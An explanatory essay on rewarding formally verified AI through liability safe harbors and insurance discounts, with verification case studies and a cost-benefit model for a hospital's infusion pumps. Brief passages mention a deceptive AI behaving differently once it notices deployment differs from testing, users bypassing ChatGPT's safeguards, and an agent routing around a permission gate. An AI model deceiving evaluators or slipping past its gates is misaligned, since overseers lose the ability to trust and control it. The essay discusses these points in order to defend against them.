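# Liability Safe Harbors and Insurance Discounts as Incentives for Formally Verified AI

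## The adoption gap and the two rewards meant to close it

Liability safe harbors and insurance discounts are two proposed rewards for companies whose AI systems come with a mathematical proof of some safety property. A safe harbor would reduce the legal consequences if such a system does harm, and a discount would make the system cheaper to insure. Some researchers favor a stricter measure, a proof mandate, which would prohibit companies from deploying an AI system without a proof of safety.

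One company, the developer, often builds an AI model that another, the deployer, puts to use. For example, a bank that runs its customer service on another firm's model is a deployer. Someone harmed by the product may try to sue either company.

### A program, a specification and a proof

Formal verification means producing a machine-checked mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, a precise written statement of what the system must or must not do. The beginner's guide to Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, gives a small example. A program takes a whole number x and returns a number y. If x is negative, the program flips the sign, and otherwise it returns x unchanged. The specification is that y is never below zero.

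A tester would try 5, −3, 0 and perhaps a few dozen more values. A proof goes by cases. If x is below zero, y is −x, which is above zero. If x is zero or more, y is x, which is not below zero. These two cases cover every whole number, so the claim always holds. The software finds and checks this proof automatically, and the check fails if a programmer later breaks the property.

But a program that ignores x and always returns 0 passes the same check. The guide tightens the specification to require that y is at least zero and is either x or −x. Only the absolute value meets both conditions. The word "verified" alone therefore tells a buyer, a judge or an insurer very little. They need to know the proved property, which is the specific claim the proof establishes.

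They also need to know the proof assumptions, the things the proof takes for granted, such as the hardware, the model of the environment and the proof checker. Whole numbers in Dafny have no upper or lower limit. In many languages with 32-bit integers, the same program returns a negative number for the input −2,147,483,648, because its positive counterpart does not fit in 32 bits. The proof is still valid for Dafny's integers, but it does not cover 32-bit ones. Larger systems have the same problem in less obvious places. For example, a proof about C source code does not by itself cover the compiler that turns the code into machine instructions, and Heiser (2026) notes that a standard compiler has hundreds of thousands of lines and probably contains bugs.

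### Liability and insurance in outline

To win a negligence claim, an injured person has to show that the defendant took less care than a reasonable company in its position would have, and that this caused the harm. Courts decide what was reasonable after the event, often considering what others in the industry do. If no one in an industry verifies their software, a company that skips verification will rarely look careless.

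Strict liability is liability for harm regardless of the care taken. Blasting with explosives is the textbook case, since the blaster must pay for a neighbor's cracked wall however careful the crew was. Under this rule a proof is no defense in court, and it helps the company only if it leads to fewer accidents. Either rule has less effect on a judgment-proof company, one that cannot pay the full damages a court could award. A start-up with $5 million in assets loses $5 million whether it causes $50 million of harm or $5 billion.

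A safe harbor is a legal rule that reduces or removes liability for those who meet a stated condition. American copyright law, for example, protects websites from damages over infringing material their users upload if they remove it when notified and meet other conditions. The protection varies in strength. An affirmative defense lets a defendant defeat or reduce a claim by proving that it met the conditions. Under a rebuttable presumption, the court accepts a conclusion, such as that the company took reasonable care, unless the other side disproves it.

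An insurance premium has to cover the claims the insurer expects to pay, plus running costs and a margin for bad years. Insurers charge less for a building with sprinklers because they expect smaller fires, and a discount for an AI system with a formally proved property would follow the same logic. An insurer that does not trust its estimate of future claims can instead write an exclusion, a clause that removes a kind of loss from coverage. Insurers especially fear correlated losses, which strike many policyholders at once from one cause, such as a flaw in an AI model they all share.

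### The case for a mandate

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, want the law to treat powerful AI roughly as it treats new medicines. A drug company must satisfy experts at the US Food and Drug Administration before it can sell a drug. A potentially harmful AI would need a proof that it meets society's safety standards before anyone could deploy it. To enforce this automatically, the law would require every supplier of sufficiently powerful hardware to ensure that it runs only code with a proof of compliance.

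The comparison with drugs is loose. Clinical trials produce statistics about a sample of patients, and Tegmark and Omohundro think evidence of that type falls short for AI. They start from the fact that a computer has a finite number of states. By a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel, any statement that is true in all models has a proof. So if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate the property, and a sufficiently powerful AI may well find it. If that AI is malicious, or works for someone who is, it will exploit the violation. Test results offer little protection because an adversary can manipulate evidence, but no amount of intelligence makes it possible to prove a false theorem. A proof is also easy to check even when it was hard to find, and one checker they cite takes about 300 lines of code.

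The Gödel step guarantees only that a proof exists, not that anyone has found it. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with length, and they are counting on AI to do the searching. The theorem also applies to a mathematical description of the machine and its surroundings, so the guarantee doesn't cover anything the description leaves out.

Tegmark and Omohundro accept that all this could be very expensive, but weigh the cost against a world economy of $105 trillion and the survival of the species. They also want compliance to rest on physical impossibility instead of "fear of sanctions from a court". Liability works through that fear, and insurance through the premiums companies pay because of it, so their disagreement with these softer incentives is fairly deep. When they write that their rule would put responsibility on those who sell and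 deploy AI, they mean that companies would have to invest in safety to get past the ban, not that the law of damages should change.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes more modest legal requirements, though it is often read as making the same demand and Tegmark and Omohundro are among its seventeen authors. Most of the paper describes a three-part method: a world model (a mathematical description of how the AI affects its surroundings), a safety specification, and a verifier that produces a checkable guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the model. The paper argues that safety-critical AI should have to meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices, and that above some threshold of risk the developer should bear the burden of showing that it does. It also says that numerical safety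 assessments would let society mandate a definite level of safety, such as a maximum yearly frequency for accidents of a given size.

The requirement is to demonstrate safety to a high standard. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot meet it, because testing is reliable only if conditions after deployment resemble the test, and a deceptive system might notice the difference. They point out that ChatGPT was evaluated for months before its release, yet users got around its safeguards within a day. But the guarantee they have in mind may be an outright proof, a bound on the probability of failure, or an estimate of such a bound that improves with more computation. They also allow that other methods might provide the same assurance, and they leave the politics largely to others. A rule of "no proof, no deployment" would go further than their text.

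The politics of a mandate have since become harder. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched a program in 2024 partly to build consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through verifiable "gatekeeper" frameworks. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann judges timely international consensus on this less likely than before. The program has moved £18 million into AI-assisted verification tools and now aims to make society more resilient. For now, companies mostly decide for themselves whether to verify, though the political difficulty is not an argument against a mandate on the merits.

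### Why companies would verify too little

The adoption gap is the difference between the verification that would benefit society and the verification that companies choose to pay for. In a hypothetical case, a proof costs a company $1 million and would prevent $400,000 in expected losses to the company and another $900,000 to customers and bystanders. Society would gain $300,000 overall, but the company doesn't buy the proof because it would lose $600,000.

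Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, attributes low adoption to this kind of calculation. For most systems, developers expect bugs to cost them less than the proofs that would eliminate them, partly because users bear the harm. He adds that verification has been so expensive that many developers would have declined it even if they had borne the full cost of their bugs. If the proof in the example cost $2 million, it would be a bad purchase for everyone, and there would be no gap to close. Kleppmann expects AI to make proofs vastly cheaper, in which case some would become worthwhile for society well before they became worthwhile for the company.

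The problem is worse for shared software. The essay *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* describes a free-rider problem in widely used open-source code, where everyone who runs the code would benefit from a proof but the cost would fall mainly on its maintainers. Cheaper proofs would only partly solve this, since no single organization would have much reason to be the first to pay for one.

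A verified product and an unverified one also look alike to buyers at purchase, and any later difference is a failure that did not happen. A seller who cannot charge more for the better product has little reason to make it. This point comes from the general economics of quality, and the two mandate papers do not develop it. Ammann comes close, observing that a proof's value depends on the parties willing to act on it, and that anyone who did not produce the proof needs good reason to believe it applies to the system they are considering. The always-zero program shows how much a buyer would have to read. Expert buyers can do that reading, though. Ahman, Bhargavan and colleagues found in *Project Everest*, a 2026 retrospective on a decade of verified security software, that proofs strongly differentiate products in the parts of industry that build mission-critical systems.

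The final obstacle is competition. Tegmark and Omohundro saw little sign that the regulations governments were drafting in 2023 would withstand competitive pressure. They describe such competition as a social dilemma, in which each party gains by acting selfishly though all would do better by cooperating. Dalrymple and colleagues use the term "safety tax" for the cost a safety measure adds, and warn that a high tax tempts companies to cut corners. They hope the tax will be lower for proofs than for testing, because specifications and methods can be reused across systems at falling cost. If they are right, the first company to verify its systems will pay the most and its rivals may be able to reuse its methods, which gives each company a reason to wait.

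A shortage of qualified specialists makes these problems worse. Miyazono (2025) calls it an obstacle in *Set Laws AI Must Prove It's Following*, a talk that argues for wider adoption of verification, and looks to AI to fill the gap.

### Verified software that few people used

How far verification has spread is contested. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) reports considerable disagreement over whether machine-checked proofs belong only in a few expensive, life-critical projects. Three pieces of software, none of them an AI system, come up repeatedly as evidence that good proofs can go unused.

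The best known is miTLS, a verified implementation of TLS, the protocol that encrypts traffic between browsers and websites. According to *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, it took ten years to develop and was little used compared with OpenSSL, its popular but unverified counterpart. One reason was that programmers would have had to rewrite applications built for OpenSSL to switch.

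This is a weaker example of a market failure than it sounds, because the market never had a finished, fully verified product to adopt. Ahman and colleagues, some of whom built the original miTLS, explain that nobody intended it for deployment. They wrote a new version that could run as ordinary C code, but never finished the machine-checked proof of the handshake, the stage at which two computers agree on their keys.

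Smaller verified parts from the same project spread widely. Mozilla added around 17 of the cryptographic algorithms to the security library Firefox uses. The Linux kernel includes one, and Python adopted a large share of the collection after a published vulnerability. Since 2021, verified code has checked the headers of every message crossing the network virtualization layer of Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The team credits readable code that ran at least as fast as the code it replaced, close work with the adopters' engineers, and the option to copy a few files without taking on an entire library.

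CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that its output behaves as the source code prescribes, which addresses much of the compiler problem described above. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* reports that CompCert is used in a few safety-critical applications and that one of the most popular surveys of software developers does not list it as an option. Programs compiled with CompCert can run slower than those compiled with its rivals, because the rivals use aggressive optimizations that nobody has verified.

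According to the same essay, seL4 is used in a few safety-critical niches. It is a verified microkernel, the small core of an operating system, and it keeps programs from interfering with one another. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 is used across a wide range of sectors* lists uses including a voice system for air traffic controllers and a helicopter that professional hackers, working for the US defense research agency DARPA, failed to take over in flight. The foundation benefits from showing a long list, but it also says that many uses cannot be made public, so outside counts are probably too low.

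There is at least one mass-market exception. In the seL4 Summit's *seL4 in software defined vehicles* (2024), the Chinese carmaker NIO described how it put an operating system based on seL4 into its ONVO car. NIO's slides also mention more than 600,000 vehicles, but that figure covers the company's whole family of operating systems, so it doesn't show how many of the vehicles contain seL4.

In all three cases, research teams had done all the proving that was ever done before most potential users had to decide whether to adopt the software. Adopters still faced rewriting, slower code in some cases, and maintaining software that few of their engineers understood. A subsidy for writing proofs would not have eased these burdens, but a reward for the companies using the software might have, if it was large enough to cover the cost of switching.

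### Two levers and three camps

Both rewards are meant for that company, though a developer could qualify too. For example, a hospital might use an AI system to set the rate of infusion pumps, with a proof that the software never commands a dose above a fixed limit. If a patient sued over an overdose, a safe harbor would let the hospital cite the proof to reduce or eliminate what it owes. With an insurance discount, the hospital would pay lower premiums because the insurer expected fewer such claims, but the patient's claim would stand and the insurer would pay it. Unlike the discount, then, the safe harbor can leave the patient with part of the loss. It also normally requires legislation, whereas an insurer can offer a discount on its own if it believes the proof will reduce claims.

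Both rewards are worth more to a company the more liability it expects. A deployer that expects no lawsuits gains nothing from a shield against them and has little reason to buy liability coverage at any price. Most published proposals for these shields and discounts would reward audits or certificates, which record somebody's judgment that a company followed good practice. Extending those proposals to machine-checked proofs can fail where a proof covers much less than an audit.

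One of the three camps in the debate wants a mandate and distrusts any scheme that companies can decline. They argue that if the worst outcome is the loss of human control over AI, a firm that turns down the discount takes that risk on everyone's behalf, and no court could award damages afterward.

Supporters of rewards answer that a mandate needs a specification for every system it covers, and nobody has an agreed formal definition of harm for a general-purpose assistant. Regulators would either ban useful products by applying the mandate strictly or let companies comply with trivial proofs by applying it loosely. With rewards, policymakers can start with properties that people already know how to specify and leave the rest of the market alone while methods improve.

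The third camp wants stronger liability with no shield. Its members think the adoption gap exists mostly because companies don't pay for the harm they cause. They argue that a company liable for all of that harm would buy a proof whenever it was worth the price, and would also keep looking for dangers outside the specification. In their view, a safe harbor weakens the incentive to look for those dangers and leaves victims to bear part of the loss. Supporters of rewards reply that full liability works only on companies that can pay, and that courts may take years to decide what an AI company owes.

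## What can be proved about an AI system, and what it costs

The infusion-pump controller, like most AI products, has three very different parts that a company might prove something about. The first is ordinary software that reads the patient's record, calls the model and sends commands to the pump. The second is a set of permissions that restricts what the system may do with the model's answers, for example by blocking any dose above a fixed limit. The third is the neural network that proposes the dose. It gets its behavior from training, so there are no written instructions to check line by line.

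By late 2026, AI had made proofs about ordinary software possible on a scale that would have seemed implausible a few years earlier. Proofs about permissions covered fairly simple rules, and proofs about networks covered narrow properties, mostly of small networks. A vendor could call its product "verified" based on any of these proofs. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about the technology but complains that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things, and says the phrase does not give him much confidence.

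### The software around the model

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a verification start-up, published a study that shows how far software proofs had advanced. It builds on OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source libraries by feeding them huge numbers of semi-random inputs and watching for failures. Each test has an entry point, a short program that passes the input to part of the library. The team turned these tests into specifications by replacing "no failure on the inputs we tried" with "no failure on any input". Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the AI model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 libraries.

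According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that the program exits normally for any input under 64 MB. This means it does not crash, misuse memory or fail an assertion, which is a check that programmers write into their code. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could only sample them.

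Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, a proof assistant that combines a language for writing proofs with a small program, called the kernel, that accepts or rejects them. Keles puts the total at a billion lines, or about eight million per library. Nobody will read that many lines, or needs to, because the kernel checks the proofs. The effort took a few weeks.

Claude also found and patched bugs that had gone undetected for years. Attempting a proof often exposes bugs because the attempt gets stuck at the case that breaks the claim. But a proof about patched code doesn't protect a company still running the old version. Claude could not prove some targets at all, and Anthropic is publishing their specifications so that others can try.

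The proofs assume a simplified computer. Each program runs as a single thread, doing one thing at a time, and contains all its library code. It runs on a RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory, under a mathematical model of the Linux operating system. The team points out that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and link them differently. A deployer with ordinary servers therefore benefits from the bug fixes but cannot claim that the theorem holds for its own machines.

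Even on the right machine, a program that never crashes can still behave incorrectly. A library that checks digital signatures could accept every forgery without crashing. Such errors are logic bugs, which Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines as behavior that conflicts with the implicit rules for how software should work. They rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. To rule them out with a proof, someone has to state those rules explicitly for each program.

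Other teams are working on the gap between the modeled computer and real ones. The security firm Zellic and its partner V12 began a project on x86 in mid-September 2026. By October 30, they had announced a proof covering a complete run of a small x86 program, from launch to exit (Leip, 2026, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*). The program uses glibc, the standard C library on most Linux machines, which made the proof much harder. For example, glibc's routine for comparing two pieces of text has 316 instructions and 45 jumps in the version the team had to handle, compared with 14 instructions and 4 jumps for the equivalent in the simpler RISC-V setting.

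Leip is unusually candid about the theorem's assumptions. The processor must match the one in the team's development machine, the operating system must grant every request for memory, and nothing outside the program may interfere with it. The theorem also allows the program to crash while glibc is starting up, before the program's own code runs. The result is still a real advance over proofs about source code, because it holds even if the compiler has bugs. But an insurer would want to know how many of its customers use a matching processor, since the theorem doesn't cover the others.

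Google DeepMind worked on a much richer property. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that verified key parts of libsignal, the reference implementation of the protocol behind the messaging app Signal. One agent, guided by people, writes specifications in Lean, another proof assistant. Other agents then search for proofs without human help. The system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel checks it against the specification that people approved, so an agent can't succeed by proving something easier.

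The proofs cover the handshake, in which two phones agree on a secret key, and the "ratchet", which keeps replacing keys as messages flow. They show that the initial key stays secret, that each party is talking to the right person, that stealing today's keys does not expose old messages, and that a conversation can become secure again after a break-in. Earlier work had proved such properties for protocols on paper. These theorems apply to the machine code of a widely used implementation, for the ARM processors found in most phones. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe them as the first to connect protocol proofs of this kind to unmodified code.

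The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, containing the specifications and the description of how the processor behaves. The company's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives the total more loosely as over three million. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the team verified a small program that uses libsignal for one-to-one sessions and messages, not the whole library. Like any proof about a protocol, this one doesn't protect messages from spyware that reads the screen.

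Microsoft is putting verified code directly into its products. *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes how the company writes new cryptographic code in the language Rust and verifies it in Lean. SymCrypt provides cryptography for Windows and the Azure cloud, so many AI deployers will run some of this code without having chosen to.

Some projects prove things about a copy of a program rather than the program itself. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude rewrite the internals of CPython, which runs almost all Python code, as functions in Lean. They tested each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before proving anything about it. By November, a second AI agent had reviewed and accepted 4,071 functions, about 16% of the total. The work led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that let ordinary Python code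 crash the interpreter or corrupt memory. That is a very good result, but only testing links the copy to the original. If the two differ on an untested input, a theorem that is true of the copy can be false of Python.

AI products depend on libraries like these to read files, encrypt traffic and run code, though the libraries are not themselves AI models. An attacker who gets in through one of them doesn't need to fool the product's model.

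### What an agent is allowed to do

An AI agent acts by sending requests to ordinary programs, which then transfer the money, delete the file or send the email. If every request has to pass through a gate, a company can prove properties of the gate without understanding the model. Suppose the rule is that no payment above $500 goes out without a person's approval. The proof assumes the model could send any request and shows that the gate stops every one that breaks the rule, so it holds even if an attacker has taken over the model.

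Mathematically, this is the same task as verifying a library against every input, so progress on ordinary software carries over. One example is Cedar, Amazon's open-source language for writing permission rules. Its developers proved in Lean that Cedar denies a request unless some rule permits it, and that a rule forbidding something always overrides a rule permitting it. These theorems are about a Lean model of Cedar. Amazon compares the model with the production code by running both on many random inputs, much as Andrews and Zhang did with Python. The theorems also don't cover whether a particular customer wrote sensible rules.

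The programs that run agents have started to get similar attention. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss an experiment by Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. Cherny asked a Claude model to formalize Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, and a couple of short prompts produced 16 sets of fixes for bugs and race conditions (errors that depend on the timing of simultaneous operations). Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification, accept that the bugs are real, but add that such an exercise finds errors very effectively without yet establishing whether the code is correct.

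A proof about permissions doesn't cover anything the agent does without going through the gate. If the agent can run commands on a machine that holds the bank password, it can send money that way, even though the theorem about the gate is still true. The gate can also enforce only what it can measure. It can check the amount and recipient of a payment, but not whether the invoice is real or a convincing fake. And a limit of $500 per payment permits 200 payments of $499, nearly $100,000 in all, unless there is also a limit on the total.

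Still, this may be the most useful of the three targets for liability and insurance. A court or an insurer can understand a rule such as "never more than $10,000 a day". Such a rule limits the damage from a model that nobody fully understands, though it can't ensure that the model makes good decisions.

### The neural network itself

Researchers have been proving properties of neural networks for about a decade. In an early landmark in 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues verified networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. They proved, for example, that if another aircraft is far away and much slower, the network's score for "no conflict" stays below a fixed threshold (lower scores are better). The proof covers every combination of speeds and angles in the specified range, including ones that no test flight would encounter.

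Each of those networks had 300 units that can be on or off, depending on the input. In principle that gives 2³⁰⁰ patterns (a 91-digit number), and a verifier has to show that none of them leads to a violation. Katz and colleagues' method avoids most of this work by ruling out large groups of patterns together. But they also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast on every network, and verification quickly becomes harder as networks grow.

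Later tools handle much larger image classifiers, usually by proving something weaker. The typical property is local robustness, which means that for a given photograph, altering any or all of its pixels by less than a set amount won't change the label. The proof doesn't show that the original label was right, and a company would need a separate proof for each photograph.

These proofs have a problem similar to the integer problem described earlier. Many verifiers use exact real numbers in their calculations, but the computer running the network rounds at every step. In 2020, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard used this difference to find images that a network misclassified even though a verifier had certified that no such images existed.

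Proving things about language models is harder still. In 2024 Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues proved minimum levels of accuracy for small transformers, the type of network behind chatbots. These networks did only one task, picking the largest of a few numbers. The proofs became shorter as the researchers better understood how a network worked, which suggests that progress will depend partly on understanding how larger models work.

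General-purpose assistants, though, are hard to verify both because their networks are large and because there is still no agreed formal definition of harm for a verifier to work from. The aircraft property could be stated formally because speeds, angles and scores are numbers. AI that is better at finding proofs would help with networks whose inputs and outputs have a clear physical meaning, but it wouldn't supply the missing definition of harm.

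When a company seeks a reward for proving a property of its AI product, the property will usually concern the software or the permissions. A mandate to prove theorems about the model's behavior would require something quite different.

### What verification used to cost

The usual benchmark is seL4, a verified microkernel. Its developers spent about 20 person-years on the proof for some 8,700 lines of C code, or roughly two lines per person per working day. This slightly overstates the effort verification requires, because it includes years spent building tools that later projects could reuse. But the original proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and some low-level code were correct, and removing such assumptions takes more work.

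CompCert, the verified compiler, took less work. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the effort at about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines of proof code.

Virgil Gligor, Adrian Perrig and David Basin argue that falling costs could make verification worthwhile for ordinary commercial software. By their figures, the cost fell from about $362 per line of code to under $40, or from $3.1 million to less than $350,000 for a program the size of seL4. These figures are not a reliable guide to the price of a particular project, because cryptographic code and operating systems present different problems, and proving that a program never crashes differs from proving that it does its job. But costs were clearly falling before AI could do much of the work.

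### What AI has made cheaper, and what it hasn't

AI has since greatly reduced the human labor of writing proofs. The best controlled comparison comes from CertiRocq, a verified compiler for Rocq's own language. Human experts had spent several months proving that one of its steps preserves the meaning of a program. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, Paraskevopoulou gave Claude that proof as a template and asked for one about a related step. Claude wrote all the code for the new proof, with human guidance. The template helped a great deal, and the experts had worked without one.

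The library study had no template of that kind for most of its targets, yet it went from tests to proofs for 239 entry points in weeks. In 2009, verifying one small kernel, seL4, took twenty person-years. The comparison exaggerates the gain, because "does not crash" is a much weaker claim than the one proved for seL4, but the gain is still big even after a large correction. Computing bills have replaced much of the wage bill, and computing bills tend to fall as models get cheaper.

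Specifications still require human work. When the cryptography company Succinct used Claude to formalize a research paper, the first step was writing a "trusted base" of definitions and theorem statements. People have to check this part by hand because the kernel can't verify that it matches what the paper means. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that writing the trusted base was harder than writing the proofs, and was the main human bottleneck. Claude's definitions worked but were hard to read, and the team spent most of its time revising them until a human auditor could follow them. Tolmach and Klaus also see the bottleneck moving from proofs to specification, modeling and the choice of assumptions. Their employer sells help with those tasks, but Succinct's experience supports their view.

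AlphaProof Code gives a rough idea of how much work remains. There are about 250 lines of proof for every line that people have to trust. A careful reader who got through 100 trusted lines an hour would need 260 hours, or six and a half working weeks, to read 26,000 lines. That is a small fraction of 20 person-years, but the reader has to understand both cryptography and Lean, and a second reader who doesn't trust the first has to start again.

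Projects have reduced the work of writing specifications by using ones that already existed in some form. Anthropic and Theorem used fuzz tests, Microsoft starts from published cryptographic standards, and Andrews and Zhang used Python's actual behavior as the reference because the language has no precise written definition. Each choice limits what a proof can establish. Fuzz tests mostly catch crashes, standards exist only for some things, and a specification based on existing behavior can include its mistakes.

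A hospital's dosing policy and a bank's refund rules have no such source to borrow from. AI can draft a formal version in minutes, so specifications have become cheaper to write. But people who know medicine still have to decide whether the draft captures what the hospital wants, and there is much less evidence that this review has become cheaper.

### How a true proof can leave the harm possible

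Suppose the pump's software has been proved never to command a flow above 20 milliliters an hour. The engineers chose that limit because the drug normally comes at a concentration of 1 milligram per milliliter, and 20 milligrams an hour is the most a patient can safely receive. Then the pharmacy sends bags at 5 milligrams per milliliter. The model proposes 15 milliliters an hour, the software confirms that this is below the limit, and the patient receives 75 milligrams an hour, nearly four times the safe maximum.

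The proof is correct. The software kept the flow below 20 milliliters an hour, as it would have for any proposal from the model. But the dose also depended on the drug's concentration in the bag, and the theorem probably did not state an assumption about that because it was only about flow. The engineers could restate the limit in milligrams and have the pump read the concentration from a barcode. That specification would be better and would prevent this accident, but it would assume that the label is correct.

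A pump that never runs would meet the same specification, so a patient who needs the drug to stay alive could die even though the proved property holds.

In 2005, researchers proved on paper that when a device joins a protected Wi-Fi network, the key it agrees on stays secret and nobody can forge the messages that set it up. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker could trick a device into installing the same key a second time. Reinstalling the key resets a counter whose values must never repeat, which lets the attacker begin to decrypt traffic. The attacker never learned the key or forged a setup message, so both proved properties still held. The proof did not include the requirement that a device install each key only once, and checking the same theorem by machine would not have revealed the omission.

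Partial verification can also mislead customers. In October 2025, Succinct and the security firm Nethermind announced a joint effort to verify the core components of SP1 Hypercube, a system that lets a computer prove to others that it ran a program correctly. After a bug came to light, *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) explained that the proofs had established strong security properties, but only for certain parts of the system. A customer who had read just the announcement could easily have believed that the proofs covered more.

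### What an outsider can check

A court or an insurer can have a proof checked without trusting the company that supplied it. Rerunning the kernel may take a lot of computing time for a very long proof, but it requires no judgment about medicine or cryptography. Rocq and Lean can also list every axiom that a theorem depends on, which exposes a proof that assumed the difficult part. If the theorem is about machine code, as in the work of Anthropic, Zellic and Google DeepMind, an investigator can compare the verified file byte for byte with the one on the deployer's computer. If the deployer has since installed an update, the files will differ and the old proof will not cover the new file.

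This is a considerable advantage over an audit report, whose reader has to trust the auditor. It is also the part of the job least likely to cause disputes.

An expert who understands both the formal language and the business has to review the specification, asking whether the property, if true, would prevent the harm at issue, and what a badly behaved system could do while still satisfying it. Someone who knows the deployment has to check the assumptions, including which processor the system uses, whether there is a way around the gate, and who loads the bags. These facts about the deployment can change after the proof is finished, even if nobody changes the software.

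Some of this cost can be shared. Leip notes that the checker and the processor model are one-time costs, while the statements about each program are new work. An insurer with a thousand customers on the same platform could pay for one careful review of the common parts and use it for all of them. Sharing would be harder in court, where each case is heard separately and each side would probably hire its own expert.

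A proof at least narrows the argument after an accident. If the proof is valid and the system violated the proved property, then one of the proof's assumptions was false. If the system did not violate the property, the harm came from something the specification didn't rule out. At the trial over the pump, the experts could quickly agree that the proof was valid and then spend their time on who was supposed to check the drug's concentration.

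## When a reward makes verification worth its cost

The hospital that runs the infusion pumps can treat a proof as an investment, paying for verification every year to avoid some losses. A small model with five quantities shows when a safe harbor or an insurance discount would change the hospital's decision.

Let p be the chance of a serious accident in a given year and H the size of the harm, so that the expected harm is p × H a year. Let f be the fraction of that harm the proof would prevent. Let C be the yearly cost of verification, counting the initial expense in installments over the life of the system. Society gains from the proof if

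f × p × H > C.

The hospital does a different sum, because some of the harm falls on other people. Let s be the share that the hospital pays for, through damages, settlements and lost business. It gains only if

s × f × p × H > C.

Suppose, for illustration, that p is 2%, H is $50 million, f is 0.6, s is 0.4 and C is $500,000. The expected harm is $1 million a year, and the proof prevents $600,000 of it for $500,000, so society gains $100,000. But the hospital saves only 40% of the $600,000, or $240,000. The proof would leave it $260,000 a year worse off, so it declines. In this model, the adoption gap consists of every proof that costs between $240,000 and $600,000.

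This is a yes-or-no version of the standard economic model of accidents in Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2005). In that model, a company can spend any amount x on care, and the chance of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. The socially best level of care minimizes x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm, where h is the harm an accident causes. A strictly liable company that pays for all the harm it causes bears both costs, so it chooses that level. This corresponds to s = 1. In practice s is lower, partly because many victims never sue and some companies cannot pay.

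### What each reward adds

Suppose the hospital buys full liability coverage from an insurer that charges exactly what it expects to pay in claims. Without the proof, the premium is $400,000, or 40% of $1 million. With the proof, it is $160,000. The discount is $240,000, the same amount the proof would have saved the hospital without insurance. The hospital can't count both the discount and the reduction in expected claims as savings, because the insurer now pays the claims.

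Shavell shows more generally that if premiums are fair and the insurer can observe how much care a company takes, an insured company minimizes the same x + p(x)h as an uninsured one. A fair discount is still useful because without it, insurance would remove the incentive to verify. If the insurer charged $400,000 with or without the proof, the hospital would save nothing by verifying.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, also concludes that insurance can improve on liability only where something else distorts companies' decisions. Trout works for an AI insurance company, but this conclusion limits the case for insurance. One of the distortions he lists is overconfidence. Suppose the hospital's managers believe the chance of an accident is 0.5% instead of 2%. They would value the proof at $60,000 a year, while an insurer that knew the true risk would offer $240,000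 off the premium. That discount would lead them to buy a $200,000 proof, but not a $500,000 one.

Real insurers also charge a loading, which covers their running costs and a margin. With a 40% loading, the hospital's premium would fall from $560,000 to $224,000, a discount of $336,000. Franzoni (2026), in *Efficient liability law with costly insurance*, gives 30–40% as the typical range and shows that the benefit of a precaution should include the loading it saves. His result concerns victims who buy their own insurance, so applying it to a deployer's liability policy goes beyond what he shows.

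The $336,000 discount may be an overestimate, since some of an insurer's costs, such as issuing the policy, don't fall with the risk. But Franzoni also puts administrative expenses at 30–40% of the whole premium, which implies a larger markup on claims. If expenses were 40% of the premium, the discount would be $400,000, and the hospital would still decline.

A safe harbor could go further and waive the liability that remains after the proof. The hospital would no longer pay its $160,000 share of the harm that the proof doesn't prevent. Ignoring the loading, its total saving would be $400,000, the full amount it originally expected to pay.

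| Change | Hospital's yearly saving | Yearly cost of the proof | Does it verify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward | $240,000 | $500,000 | No |
| Fair insurance discount | $240,000 | $500,000 | No |
| Discount with a 40% loading | $336,000 | $500,000 | No |
| Waiver of all remaining liability | $400,000 | $500,000 | No |
| Hospital pays for all harm (s = 1) | $600,000 | $500,000 | Yes |
| Cheaper proof | $240,000 | $200,000 | Yes |

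A waiver combined with the loading would be enough to make verification worth its cost. A hospital that would otherwise pay the full $560,000 premium could stop buying insurance and come out $60,000 ahead. Patients would then have no claim against the hospital or its insurer.

### Changing the numbers

If the other numbers stay the same, the hospital verifies without any reward when the yearly chance of an accident exceeds about 4.2%, the harm exceeds about $104 million, the hospital pays for more than 83% of the harm, or the proof costs less than $240,000. A better proof would not be enough, because even one that prevented every accident would save the hospital only $400,000, which is less than the proof costs.

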